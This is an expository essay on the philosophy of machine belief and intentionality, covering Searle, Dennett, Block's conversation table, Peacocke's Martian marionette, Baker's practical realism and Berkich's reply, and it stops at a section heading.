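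McCarthy protested that he had never attributed beliefs to telephones and light switches. He attributed beliefs to a system only when that was the best way to express what someone knew about it, as when we tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it. This answers the worry that everything would count as having beliefs, but it doesn't meet the demand for something intrinsic to the system, because the best way to express a person's knowledge depends partly on who that person is.

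In later work Searle distinguished three kinds of intentionality. A driver who believes that the A3 is closed has intrinsic intentionality, since her belief is about the road however anyone else interprets it. The word "closed" on her map has derived intentionality. It really is about the road, but only because people use it that way. As-if intentionality is a figure of speech and involves no real mental state. Hauser (1994), in *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Searle's example of water that "tries to get to the bottom of the hill". For Searle, the symbols in a computer have at most derived intentionality, and the computer itself has beliefs only in the as-if sense.

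Hauser replied that we don't hear all such talk as equally figurative. "DOS recognized the print command", said of his computer's operating system, sounds like a plain report, while "DOS maliciously erased my files because it hates me" sounds like a joke. He also noted that his printer stood to the east of his computer, so starting the printer and sending electricity east were the same event. Yet the computer was programmed to start the printer, not to send electricity east, and it would still have started the printer if he had moved it to the west. So the choice between these two descriptions isn't entirely up to us, because it depends on which program is running, and that is a fact about the machine. Searle could accept this and still deny that it is a fact about a mind.

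Searle usually answered that a computer lacks a mind because its symbols mean something to us but nothing to the computer. In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, a debate between Hauser and Rapaport (2005) about whether a calculator thinks, Hauser argues that this answer threatens to turn into a claim about consciousness. If "meaning something to the computer" depends on what it is like to be the computer, then no outward test could settle it, for computers or for other people. He prefers Dretske's proposal that a sign has meaning for a system when the thing it signifies can cause the system to produce it. Dogs can cause a person to think "dog", but they have no such effect on a computer that merely stores the sentence "dogs are animals". Even this proposal seems too strict to Hauser, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, could write meaningfully about colours and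 sounds.

Dennett replied to Searle by agreeing that artefacts have only derived intentionality and arguing that people's intentionality is derived too. In an essay he circulated in 1986, he described the "two-bitser" (from "two bits", slang for a quarter), a coin detector in an American soft-drink machine. When someone inserts a quarter, the detector goes into a state that we might translate as "this is a US quarter". Sometimes a worthless metal slug puts it into the same state, and we say that it has made a mistake. But it counts as a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters and slugs, only because of the purposes of the people who build and use it.

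Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 came from the same metal stock as US quarters, and ordinary vending machines can't tell the two apart. A quarter-balboa puts the machine into the same state a US quarter did, but in Panama that state means "this is a quarter-balboa", and a US quarter now counts as a slug. According to Dennett, when the meaning changed depends on how the machine got there. If the local Pepsi franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, the state had its new meaning from the first coin. If the machine arrived by accident, the state meant nothing at first and acquired its new meaning when someone saw a use for the machine. Once we know this history, there is no further fact about what the state really means.

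The philosopher Jerry Fodor dismissed the vending machine as irrelevant when Dennett first mentioned it to him, because he thought Searle was right about artefacts. But Dennett wanted to make the same point about people as about the machine. Suppose we take a man called Jones to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to a different species. He sees one and takes it for a horse. Either he believes, falsely, that he is seeing a horse, or he believes, correctly, that he is seeing one of the local animals. Those who believe in intrinsic intentionality think there must be a fact about which belief he has, even if nobody can discover it, but Dennett saw no reason to think so.

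He supported this with a story about a robot. You want to sleep in a capsule until 2401, so you build a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and stay out of danger. To last four centuries, it will have to make its own plans and bargain with other robots, and it may pursue projects you would have hated. If artefacts can have only derived intentionality, the robot's plans are about things only because of your purposes. But biologists such as Richard Dawkins describe humans as survival machines too, shaped by natural selection to preserve their genes, so if the robot's intentionality derives from its origins, ours does as well.

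Dennett acknowledged that the comparison is weak in one respect, because you have purposes when you build the robot, whereas genes can't think and natural selection has no foresight. Searle's side can reply that we can't have derived our intentionality from something that had none. Dennett's example doesn't show that the two-bitser believes anything, and he didn't need it to, but it still damages the argument that a machine has no beliefs because we made it. If an unthinking process can produce creatures with beliefs, having a designer doesn't by itself rule beliefs out. Dretske, who mostly sided with Searle about existing computers, allowed that an artefact might acquire intentionality of its own by learning from its surroundings. Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of the learning period, after which the artefact's responses could start to count as mistakes.

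### Block's table of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block used an imagined machine that converses perfectly without thinking to argue against a refined version of the Turing test. In the original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Because judges can be wrong, Block replaced them with a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. The word "capacity" lets the definition cover people who are paralysed or who pretend to be stupid.

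To build the machine, programmers start with the enormous but finite set of sentence sequences that someone could type in an hour. They keep only the sequences that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep that party in character, they might ask themselves what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. Each time the judge answers, the machine only repeats this process, using the conversations that begin with all the sentences typed so far.

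In a smaller version, the programmers write only one reply to each thing the judge might say. They arrange the conversations as a tree that branches wherever the judge has a choice. If the judge could make only three different remarks at each turn, the programmers would need three replies for the first turn, nine for the second and twenty-seven for the third.

The intentional stance works very well on this machine. Anyone who knows what Aunt Bertha believes about her nephew can predict the machine's replies about as well as they could predict hers. Yet Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compared the machine to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is really copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. He thought the machine would be just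 as stupid even if no one had written its table and it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, because looking things up in a list is too simple to count as thinking.

The table would need about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies to cover an hour's conversation. Block considered an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations. The tree is smaller because the programmers choose only one reply to each possible remark. If the judge speaks first and makes 50 of the 100 remarks, they need 10¹⁵ replies for the first turn, 10³⁰ for the second, and so on up to 10⁷⁵⁰ for the last, which accounts for almost all of the total.

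The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If the programmers could store one reply on each atom, they could cover the judge's first five remarks, which require about 10⁷⁵ replies, but not the sixth, which requires 10⁹⁰. Even if the judge could choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn, fifty turns would require 10¹⁵⁰ replies.

Dennett raised this problem at a conference in Cincinnati in 1978, when he responded to an early version of the paper. He proposed adding a condition to the definition that would exclude the table, namely that the system must respond sensibly without its search growing exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block answered that adding this condition concedes his main point, because it concerns what goes on inside the machine. He added that the condition is either too weak or too strong. It is too weak if the system only has to postpone the exponential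 growth for long enough, because some version of the table might then qualify, at least in a universe where matter could hold unlimited information. It is too strong if the system has to avoid that growth altogether, because human brains may only postpone it too, in which case we would not qualify.

Nobody could build the table, but Block said that it only has to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were just the capacity for sensible conversation, anything with that capacity would be intelligent, including machines that the laws of physics forbid. His reply seems right, and it applies equally to the claim that having a belief is just being predictable as if one had it. But the case gives us little reason to doubt any machine we actually meet. No real machine could hold an unrestricted hour-long conversation with such a table, so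 one that converses sensibly for an hour must be doing something else.

Dennett's point about size therefore works better as a claim about evidence than as an amendment to a definition. The wider the range of a system's sensible behaviour, the fewer ways there are to produce it with the matter and time available. On this reading, we can learn a good deal about what is inside a system from its behaviour, but this doesn't support the claim that what is inside doesn't matter.

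A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is right, Block's case doesn't show that the processes matter. The machine can't discuss today's news, but Block had already replied that an intelligent castaway couldn't either. He also argued that a finite table could in principle cover everything a robot might see and hear in a given period, as well as everything a judge might type. Defending the definition this way therefore requires a difference in behaviour that a larger table couldn't remove.

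### Peacocke's Martian marionette

In 1983 the British philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a case in which a computer on Mars controls a human body whose brain has been removed. The computer contains a vast but finite list of conditionals that specify what a typical human being would do given a certain past and a certain present stimulation. The Body, as Peacocke called it, would therefore behave exactly as a human being would in any circumstances. Peacocke held that it is "just a Martian marionette" and has no beliefs or desires.

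His argument requires us to accept that the Body behaves fully as a believer would, and that something whose movements are caused this way has no beliefs. The second premise combines two unusual features of the case, distance and the list, but distance doesn't seem to be the problem. If surgeons moved a woman's living brain to Mars and connected it to her body by radio, most of us would say that she still had her beliefs, although her reactions would be very slow because a signal takes at least three minutes each way. The Body also differs from a puppet with a Martian thinking on its behalf, because in Peacocke's story the list takes the place of the thinking, as it does in Block's machine.

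An interpretationist can accept that the Body has beliefs, because the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns it beliefs. On this view, our reluctance to agree is a prejudice about mechanisms. The reply is consistent, but it would be awkward for Dennett, who had told Stich that discovering remote control by Martians could upset our view of people as believers.

Other interpretationists can agree with Peacocke. *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire* (2021) discusses an account by the philosopher Robert Williams, on which a subject has a belief only if it has a distinct, repeatable inner state that plays the role of a belief. The best interpretation then determines what that state is about. Block's tree appears to fail this test. If Aunt Bertha believes that her nephew is a fool, then on Williams's account she has an inner state that can recur whenever the subject comes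 up. But each entry in the tree belongs to one exact conversation, so the machine has no single state that it is in whenever it is about to call him a fool. The Body also appears to fail the test, because the conditionals on its list depend on its whole past.

Peacocke's case therefore counts against the view that behaviour alone settles what something believes, but an interpretationist can answer it by adding a condition about inner states. Like Block's table, it gives us little reason to doubt the beliefs we attribute to anything we are likely to meet. A list that covered a whole human life would be far larger than one that covered an hour of typing.

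Searle, Block and Peacocke all held that whether something has beliefs or thoughts depends partly on how it produces its behaviour, but they disagreed about which ways qualify. Searle required causal powers equal to those of the brain and left it to science to find out what else might have them. Block thought that Martians who behaved as we do could be intelligent even if they processed information quite differently, and that some systems like the Chinese room could be intelligent too. He excluded only processes that were too simple, and admitted that he wished he could say more about the "richness" that his table lacked.

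## Baker's case against instrumentalism, 1981 to 1995

Lynne Rudder Baker was an American philosopher who taught at Middlebury College and later at the University of Massachusetts. In *Saving Belief* (1987), she argued against the view that belief is not a scientifically valid concept but that it is often useful to treat people, animals and even computers as if they had beliefs. In 2026, Wikipedia's article on belief cited the book but mistakenly named Baker, along with Dennett, as one of the view's main defenders.

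According to the article, the book surveys four approaches. Our ordinary understanding of belief may be correct, as Fodor thought. It may be close enough to be useful until a better psychology replaces it, a view the article attributes to Stich. It may be simply wrong, as Churchland thought, or wrong but worth keeping for prediction. Perhaps an editor mistook Baker, who was surveying these views, for a supporter of the last one. The publisher's description of *Saving Belief* lists Fodor, Stich, Churchland and Dennett among the philosophers whose ideas Baker examined critically, so she was arguing with someone from each camp. In the first part of the book, she argued that we can't reduce concepts such as belief to concepts that have nothing to do with meaning or aboutness. In the second, she argued that we can't do without concepts such as belief, and that they need no foundation in physicalism,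 roughly the view that everything is physical.

Baker's disagreement with Dennett went back at least to *Why Computers Can't Act* (1981), where she called her point "a kind of converse" of his. As she read him, Dennett held that we may describe any system as having beliefs and desires if it is convenient to do so. Baker held that we must describe some things, such as persons, this way to understand them at all, and that their beliefs include some that only the word "I" can express. A tool for prediction is optional because we can replace it with a better one, but Baker didn't think belief was optional in this way.

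### Denying that anyone believes anything

Baker called the seventh chapter of the book "The Threat of Cognitive Suicide", and the threat comes from eliminativism. Suppose a philosopher publishes a paper which concludes that nobody has ever believed anything, and she wants readers to accept this for the reasons she gives. To accept a conclusion is ordinarily to come to believe it, and to have a reason for it is to believe something else that supports it. Even asserting the conclusion sincerely expresses a belief. So if the paper is right, its author hasn't asserted anything, and nobody has a reason to accept what she wrote.

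The argument shows at most that nobody could be in a position to assert that there are no beliefs. Making the claim conflicts with the claim itself, as when someone says aloud "I am not speaking now". This doesn't prove that there are beliefs, because on a planet of bare rock it would still be true that nobody believes anything.

Churchland had answered a simpler version of the argument in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). He compared it to a defence of vitalism, the old theory that living things are alive because they contain a vital spirit. A vitalist might say that anyone who denies that vital spirit exists refutes himself, because if he were right he would have no vital spirit, so he would be dead and his words would be meaningless. This is a bad argument because it assumes the vitalist's own account of what makes something alive. Churchland thought his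 critics similarly assumed that assertion requires belief, which is part of the theory he expected neuroscience to replace.

The comparison defeats the quick version, but biologists who gave up vital spirit could eventually say what being alive consists in instead. An eliminativist would likewise have to explain how asserting something differs from making a noise, and how accepting a conclusion for good reasons differs from being hypnotised into it, without relying on anything that plays the same role as belief. If her explanation involved inner states that represent how things are and change in response to evidence, many people would say that she had rediscovered beliefs. She could reply that nobody in 1750 could have explained life without vital spirit, and that neuroscience needs time too. She may also be able to draw on other mental states, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's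 *Eliminative Materialism* defines the view as the denial of some or all of the mental states that common sense recognises. Baker's argument therefore leaves eliminativists with a lot to explain but doesn't refute them.

Other opponents of eliminativism have preferred not to rely on the "cognitive suicide" argument. The philosopher William Lycan listed it among the arguments his own case does without. He thought a more powerful defence could start from the claim that we can't predict, reason, deliberate or understand without attributing beliefs. Baker argued something close to this in the second part of her book.

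The argument seems to work better against hard instrumentalism than against Churchland, who can at least hope to state his theory one day without mentioning beliefs. Hard instrumentalists also deny that there are beliefs, but they say that attributing beliefs helps us predict things, and a person who predicts something believes that it will happen. A driver can pretend that her navigation app has beliefs, but if her own beliefs are only pretend too, it is unclear who is doing the pretending.

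### No stable middle way

Baker took up Dennett's theory in the next chapter, "Instrumentalism: Back from the Brink?", and based an article, *Instrumental Intentionality* (1989), on that chapter. The article starts from the view, held by many physicalists, that either beliefs, desires and intentions are scientifically respectable or every statement that attributes one to somebody is false. Representationalists hope for the first, while Churchland expected the second. Dennett seemed to offer a third option, since on his early view an attribution could be a good one even if scientists never found anything that matched it. Baker concluded that there is no such option, because Dennett's official theory conflicts irresolvably with his actual treatment of its key concepts.

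Asking what Dennett meant by design helps spell out the conflict. In his official theory, something is an intentional system only relative to somebody's strategy for predicting it, but he also said the strategy works with people and animals because natural selection designed them well. The design stance is itself a strategy for prediction, so a mouse may have a design only relative to somebody's strategy. Alternatively, its design may be a fact about the mouse, whether or not anyone wants to predict it.

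If design is relative to a strategy, Dennett has explained the success of one useful description of the mouse by giving another. The only facts about the mouse that don't depend on a strategy are then the ones we describe from the physical stance, and those don't include beliefs. A physicalist who accepts this should conclude that, strictly, neither the mouse nor we have beliefs, which is eliminativism.

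If design is a fact about the mouse, then natural selection has given it states whose function is to register where the cat is and steer the mouse the other way. Those states could make it true that the mouse believes the cat is on its left, even if nobody ever found it useful to say so. Beliefs would then be scientifically respectable, as states with a biological function, and Dennett would be left with the first of the physicalist's two options. He needs design to be real enough to explain why his method works without determining what the mouse believes.

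Dennett could reply that a statement can be relative to something and still be true. Whether Wiesbaden is on a driver's left or right depends on which way she is going along the A3, but she can still be wrong about which side it is on. What a mouse believes might likewise depend on a stance without being decided by whoever takes it. Dennett's story about the coin detector in Panama suggests that he would have treated design the same way, since someone who doesn't know the detector's history can be wrong about what it is for.

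A harder problem is that taking a stance towards something already requires attitudes, because whoever takes it wants to predict the thing and expects the method to work. If the mouse has beliefs only in relation to a biologist's strategy, then the biologist has a strategy only in relation to somebody else's, and so on without end. Dennett can sensibly stop the regress by saying that nobody has to take the stance, as long as the predictions would be correct if someone did. But whether they would be correct is a fact about the mouse, and it was a fact before there were any biologists. This answer keeps the mouse's beliefs but gives up the claim that they are relative to anyone's strategy, and that claim is a large part of what made Dennett's theory instrumentalist.

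There is a good case that instrumentalism is unstable if it means that usefulness is all there is to belief, but this doesn't rule out every position between reducing beliefs and eliminating them. Behaviour might contain real regularities that we can describe only in terms of belief, even if no single brain state corresponds to each one. Dennett later defended a view of this sort. Baker thanked Dennett for commenting on a draft and noted in the article that he might no longer hold all the views she attributed to him.

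### Practical realism

Baker developed her own account, practical realism, in *Explaining Attitudes* (1995). She opposed it to what she called the Standard View, according to which beliefs, if there are any, consist of brain states. In the chapter "Belief without reification" she observed that materialists who agree on little else share this view, whether or not they want to reduce beliefs to brain states. Eliminativists share it too, since they think that if nothing in the brain is fit to be a belief, there are no beliefs. If the Standard View is false, that inference fails, and physicalists no longer have to choose between finding beliefs in the brain and denying that beliefs exist.

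Meijers's *Explaining Beliefs*, a collection of essays by Baker's critics, describes her practical realism as the view that beliefs are attitudes of persons and show in what people say, think and do. What a person would say, think and do in other circumstances also counts. Beliefs are in some ways like debts. A woman who owes her bank 10,000 euros really is in debt, and this may explain why she works at weekends, but the debt is not something inside her body. Nor is she in debt merely because it is useful to treat her as a debtor. She needed a working brain to take out the loan, and she needs one to believe anything, but Baker claims that no particular state of her brain has to be the belief.

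Like Dennett, Baker looked to the conduct of the whole creature. But Dennett hoped to explain belief by showing how useful predictions are possible in a world of mechanisms, while Baker thought belief needed no such explanation. She had remarked in 1981 that nobody can define terms like "belief" without using other terms of the same kind. For instance, when we describe what a person would say, we already treat her as meaning something by it.

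Baker thought a central motive for the Standard View was a point about causes, which is also a natural objection to practical realism. We say that a driver left the A3 because she believed it was closed. But her hands turned the wheel because events in her brain and nerves made her muscles contract. If her belief doesn't consist of any of those events, it seems to have had nothing to do with moving her hands, and it can't be why she left.

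Baker answered that a belief can causally explain an action without consisting of a brain state. On this approach, the belief explains the action because of how the action depends on it. The driver would have stayed on the A3 if she hadn't believed it was closed, and given the rest of her situation, that belief was enough to make her leave. Debt explains weekend work in the same way, and nobody thinks this requires the debt to be part of the worker's body. In *Commonsense Psychology*, Gall (2014) reads Baker's and Dennett's replies to Fodor as suggesting a similar idea, that we explain people's actions with a different conception of causation from the one that applies to physical events.

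This answer is enough to show that beliefs can explain what people do without being inner objects. A representationalist will still ask why the driver would have stayed on the motorway without the belief, and will expect the explanation to mention something in her brain. Baker could agree that the driver's brain is involved without agreeing that any one state of it is the belief. But it would be awkward for Baker if neuroscientists discovered that each belief had its own brain state, which appeared when the person acquired the belief, produced the relevant behaviour, and disappeared when the person changed their mind.

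Practical realism gave Baker another way to resist eliminativism. Gall quotes her distinction, from 1999, between two meanings of "folk psychology". It can mean our practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires, hopes and fears, or a philosophical account of that practice, which says that the practice applies a primitive theory. Churchland needed the second meaning, because a practice can't turn out to be false the way the theory of phlogiston did. Lycan thought everyday psychology is a theory, but he acknowledged that denying this would undercut every known defence of eliminativism.

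### The argument that computers can't act

Baker's most direct treatment of machines is the 1981 paper. Her argument has three premises:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.

She concluded that machines are not agents.

The first premise is a matter of definition. Baker's account of intention draws on the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend something is to be disposed to think, and endorse, a thought such as "I shall go home". The person doesn't have to put the thought into words. It connects him to the action in a practical way that can move him to act, so it is more than a prediction that he will go home.

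The second premise concerns the "I" in that thought. To intend to go home, Jones has to think of the person going home as himself, not merely as somebody who happens to be Jones. Baker argued that intentions about other people work the same way. If Jake intends Dan to go home, then Jake intends to do something himself, such as tell Dan to leave. Intentions also rest on beliefs about oneself. Woodrow Wilson couldn't have intended to make the world safe for democracy without believing that he was in a position to influence other nations, or while believing that the outcome was already fixed whatever he intended.

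Baker told the story of J. Johnson, a New York multimillionaire, to show that this way of thinking about oneself is irreducible. Kidnappers hit him on the head and leave him by a road in Vermont. He wakes with no memory of who he is, finds work on a sheep farm, and reads in the newspapers about J. Johnson, the missing millionaire. He believes that J. Johnson is wealthy but doesn't believe that he himself is wealthy. Then he wins the Vermont lottery and, around the same time, reads that J. Johnson's businesses have collapsed. Now he believes that he himself is wealthy, but not that J. Johnson is. Since he can have either belief without the other, they are different beliefs, even though both are about him.

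The story is convincing about people, but the third premise is about machines and needs separate support. Baker pointed out that a computer doesn't acquire a first-person perspective by printing the word "I", just as a bottle of poison doesn't acquire one from a label that says "Don't drink me". She thought it unreasonable to ask what a machine would have to do to show that it had a first-person perspective. We would have to state the conditions without using first-person language, and the J. Johnson story shows that such a description always leaves something out. The argument showed only that nobody can list observable conditions that would be enough. Baker said it was not an argument that "we could never conceivably be justified" in attributing a first-person perspective to a machine.

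She then argued that nobody could program a first-person perspective. A program applies rules to data, but no rule leads from facts about a person to the thought "that person is me." Oedipus knew that somebody had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, yet he didn't conclude that he was Laius's killer. Baker inferred that if even self-conscious people have no rule for this step, there can hardly be a rule that would make a machine self-conscious.

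This argument confuses the rules a thinker follows with the rules her brain might obey. People don't recognise themselves by applying a recipe, but they don't recognise faces that way either, and computers can be very good at recognising faces. The process that led Oedipus to the truth may have consisted of steps a computer could carry out, even though he couldn't have written them down.

Baker's last argument was that a computer can be wrong about whom it means by "I", while a person can't. If Smith says "I have heartburn", she may be wrong, because she may be having a mild heart attack, but she can't be wrong about whose chest hurts. Baker then imagined a computer, Q, that answers questions about itself and about another computer, R. Q keeps the two apart when the answer calls for a name, but whenever it calls for "I", Q answers as if it were R. She concluded that for a computer "I" is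 just another name, which it can apply to the wrong thing, so "Q believes that it is overheating" means no more than "Q believes that Q is overheating". She compared this to self-defrosting refrigerators, for which there is no difference between defrosting oneself and defrosting a refrigerator that happens to be oneself.

Retelling the J. Johnson story with a machine casts doubt on this. Suppose a warehouse has twenty robots. Each drives to the charger when its own gauge reads low. Each also keeps a numbered table of all the robots' batteries, so that it can take over the work of any robot that is running out of power. Robot 7 has lost the record of its own number. When a message reports that robot 7 is nearly flat, it enters this in the table and sets off to do robot 7's work. It goes to the charger only when its own gauge drops. If we describe this robot in terms of beliefs at all, we have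 to say that it believed robot 7 was running out of power before it believed that it was running out itself. Otherwise we would predict that it would go to the wrong end of the warehouse. Baker could reply that the robot has no idea of itself and merely has a gauge that controls its wheels. She may be right, but then her test, which asks whether we need first-person language to describe a thing, doesn't separate self-conscious beings from machines.

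If Baker's conclusion is right, a computer can't have wicked intentions or try to avoid mistakes. It can't lie, because lying requires an intention to deceive, and it can't make assertions, ask questions or make promises, since these are intentional actions too. Baker ended by saying that a computer can "never have a will of its own".

### Berkich's reply

Berkich (2018) wrote *Machine Intentions* partly in homage to Baker, whom he described as a valued mentor. He pointed out that to conclude that a computer can never have a will of its own, she needs the premise that machines necessarily lack a first-person perspective. She stated only that they lack one, which leaves open that a future machine might have one. But he mainly disputed her second premise, that intentions require such a perspective.

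He preferred Davidson's account of intention to Castañeda's. On Davidson's account, a person acts with an intention if she favours some result, believes that her action will bring it about, and this attitude and belief cause her action in the right way. Suppose Smith wants to go to London, England, and boards a plane marked "London". The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England without Smith noticing. Smith gets where he intended to go, but only by accident. A first-person perspective is not among Davidson's conditions.

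Baker could object that the belief in this account is still a first-person one, since Smith has to believe that he himself will get to London. Berkich replied that an agent only has to represent the thing that is in fact itself, without thinking of it as "I". In his example, a sabre-toothed tiger would probably catch Thog the caveman if Thog had to think "I shall climb this tree" before he climbed it. The example is weaker than it looks, because Castañeda required only a disposition to have such thoughts, which Thog may have even if he climbs without thinking anything. Still, it is hard to see why a creature that has never had a thought about itself couldn't climb a tree in order to escape.

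Berkich also thought that Baker had too narrow an idea of programming. He thought she treated every machine like the wind-up toy car in his example, which has a notched plastic disc that turns the wheels, so whoever cuts the notches decides the route. But machines can gather information through sensors and learn by trial and error, and some run programs that no person wrote. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers made their own maps and compared possible routes around slopes and obstacles. Berkich saw this as the crudest sort of intention, but he admitted that it takes further argument to show that a machine can have attitudes such as belief at all.

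The rovers are not a counterexample to Baker's argument from Oedipus. Their cameras gave them facts that their programmers didn't have, but she claimed that no amount of such information leads to a first-person thought, whatever its source. Berkich gets closer to the issue on his course page *Baker's Argument*, where he wrote that the important question is whether small, precise steps of any kind could produce a first-person perspective, rather than whether a programmer could write one. He conceded that nobody knows how to answer this, and that there is some presumption that such steps couldn't.

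Baker later weakened her own position. In a 2013 book that Berkich quotes, she described a dog that buries a bone and later digs it up. The dog reasons from its own point of view but needs no concept of itself. Baker called this a rudimentary first-person perspective, which human infants also have, and held that it was enough for a minimal kind of agency. In her view, only persons have the robust perspective she had written about in 1981. Berkich suggested that machines might have the rudimentary kind. Robot 7 would be a candidate, since it responds to its own low battery without any concept of itself.

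### What this implies about machine belief

The 1981 paper's conclusion is about action, and Baker said less about belief. She granted that computers have thoughts, but only in the weak sense of having internal states with propositional content, and only "for the purpose of this discussion, but not in general". She wanted to give machines the benefit of the doubt and found it hard to see how anyone could settle the question directly. But she denied that a computer has genuine beliefs about itself, or any of the attitudes that depend on them, such as vanity and self-deception. The belief that the A3 is closed has no "I" in it, so her argument doesn't settle whether a navigation app could have it.

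Practical realism suggests an answer, though Baker didn't state it herself. If beliefs depend on what someone would say, think and do, then an entry for the A3 in the app's database doesn't show that the app believes the road is closed, and the lack of such an entry wouldn't show that a more complicated machine lacked the belief. In this respect, it is easier for a machine to have beliefs under practical realism than under representationalism. But Baker understood saying something as an intentional action. If she was right in 1981 that computers can't act or make assertions, then the app isn't saying anything when it shows a closed road, and neither is a chatbot when it answers a question. Together, her 1981 argument and her 1995 account suggest that computers have no beliefs. Someone who accepts the account but rejects the argument could reach the opposite conclusion about a machine that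 converses sensibly and pursues goals over a long period.

Baker's arguments against instrumentalism don't show that computers have beliefs either. If denying all belief is self-defeating, that shows only that whoever denies it has beliefs. One can therefore be a realist about people's beliefs and an instrumentalist about those of computers, much as Searle was.

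## Dennett's claim that beliefs are real patterns, 1981 to 2009

Baker's charge of instability fits Dennett's view in 1971, when he held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategy. He was already moving away from that view in *True Believers* (1981), which he considered "the flagship expression" of his position, according to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. In *True Believers* he called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though one we can discern only by taking the intentional stance and confirm only by checking how well that stance predicts. The claim that Dennett thought belief attributions useful but untrue describes, at most, his work of the 1970s.

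Dennett admitted that he had invited a more extreme reading of his view, on which something could be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. He clarified that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it would work does not depend on us.

A correct prediction does not always show that a thing has beliefs. Dennett imagined attributing to the lectern in his lecture room the belief that it was at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern did. But everyone already knew it would, and Dennett had chosen the belief and desire to fit.

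### The Martians who know only physics

The philosopher Robert Nozick had suggested a difficult case in which Martians are such good physicists that they can predict everything we do from the motions of particles. They can predict the closing Dow Jones average days in advance without thinking of anyone as wanting to buy or sell. They have no more need to attribute beliefs to us than an engineer has to attribute them to a thermostat. If we count as believers only because people need a shortcut for predicting us, then it seems that we aren't believers from the Martians' point of view.

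Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something that is really there. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict the exact movements of his fingers and vibrations of his vocal cords. But the market would have gone on in the same way if he had used his other hand or different words, or if a colleague had placed the order. All these movements are ways of ordering 500 shares, just as many differently built devices are spark plugs because they do the same job in an engine.

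The Martians could answer that they can also calculate what would have happened in each of those cases. They would then have a very long list of movements with the same effect on the market. But to say what those movements have in common, they would need the idea of an order for shares, which is not part of physics.

Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone and gather from what she says that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She also asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after tracing the car's whole journey, including when it brakes five miles away to avoid a collision. He can't see how anyone could predict this from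 a few sentences.

Dennett pointed out that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who competes with a human already treats her as a believer. He concluded that the Martians might not notice that we have beliefs, but they couldn't lack the concept of belief, since beings who observe, theorise and communicate must think of themselves as having beliefs.

### Enriching the thermostat

Dennett still held that being predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer. This makes it sound easy to be a believer, since the method works a little even on a thermostat. He answered that a system can't be predictable in great detail and variety unless its internal organization meets severe conditions, and he explained this by imagining gradual improvements to a thermostat.

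Nothing in an ordinary thermostat makes its state about temperature. The same device would regulate the water in a tank if it were connected to a float and a valve, and with other connections it could control the speed of a train. We might say that the thermostat believes the room is too cold, but going by the device alone, we can say only that it takes something to be too far one way or the other.

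Suppose we give the device an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. We teach it enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. We also let it choose its own fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the draught-proofing. Each addition rules out some of the other jobs the device might have been doing. A device that looks for shivering people and buys heating oil couldn't be moved to a water tank without either detecting the change or failing to work properly. At some point only one interpretation of its states remains workable, and Dennett was then willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this room.

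He thought that this also makes an inner state a representation. In his view, we first find that the intentional stance works on a thing, and then interpret some of its inner states as representations because of how they help regulate its behaviour, rather than finding representations inside it first and concluding from them that it has beliefs.

Even a person's beliefs can in principle be interpreted in more than one way. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth exactly like ours, except that what people there call water has a different chemical composition. Someone who woke up there would never know, much as the thermostat can't distinguish a room from a tank. But a person would notice almost any other change in surroundings, while a thermostat would work unchanged in countless different ones. Dennett saw "no magic moment" between thermostats and people at which real representation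 begins.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who was mostly on Dennett's side, thought that we should not attribute beliefs to the systems at the bottom of this scale. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) imagined a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. That one rule covers everything it does to get food, so there is no reason to mention what it thinks or wants. Another animal might get food by many different movements, prompted by many different sights, smells and sounds. These episodes are united only by the fact that the animal does what it thinks will bring it food. Bennett proposed that we may attribute beliefs only when doing so unites episodes that would otherwise be unrelated. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he observed that a single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so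 the thermostat fails this condition.

### Centres of gravity and lost socks

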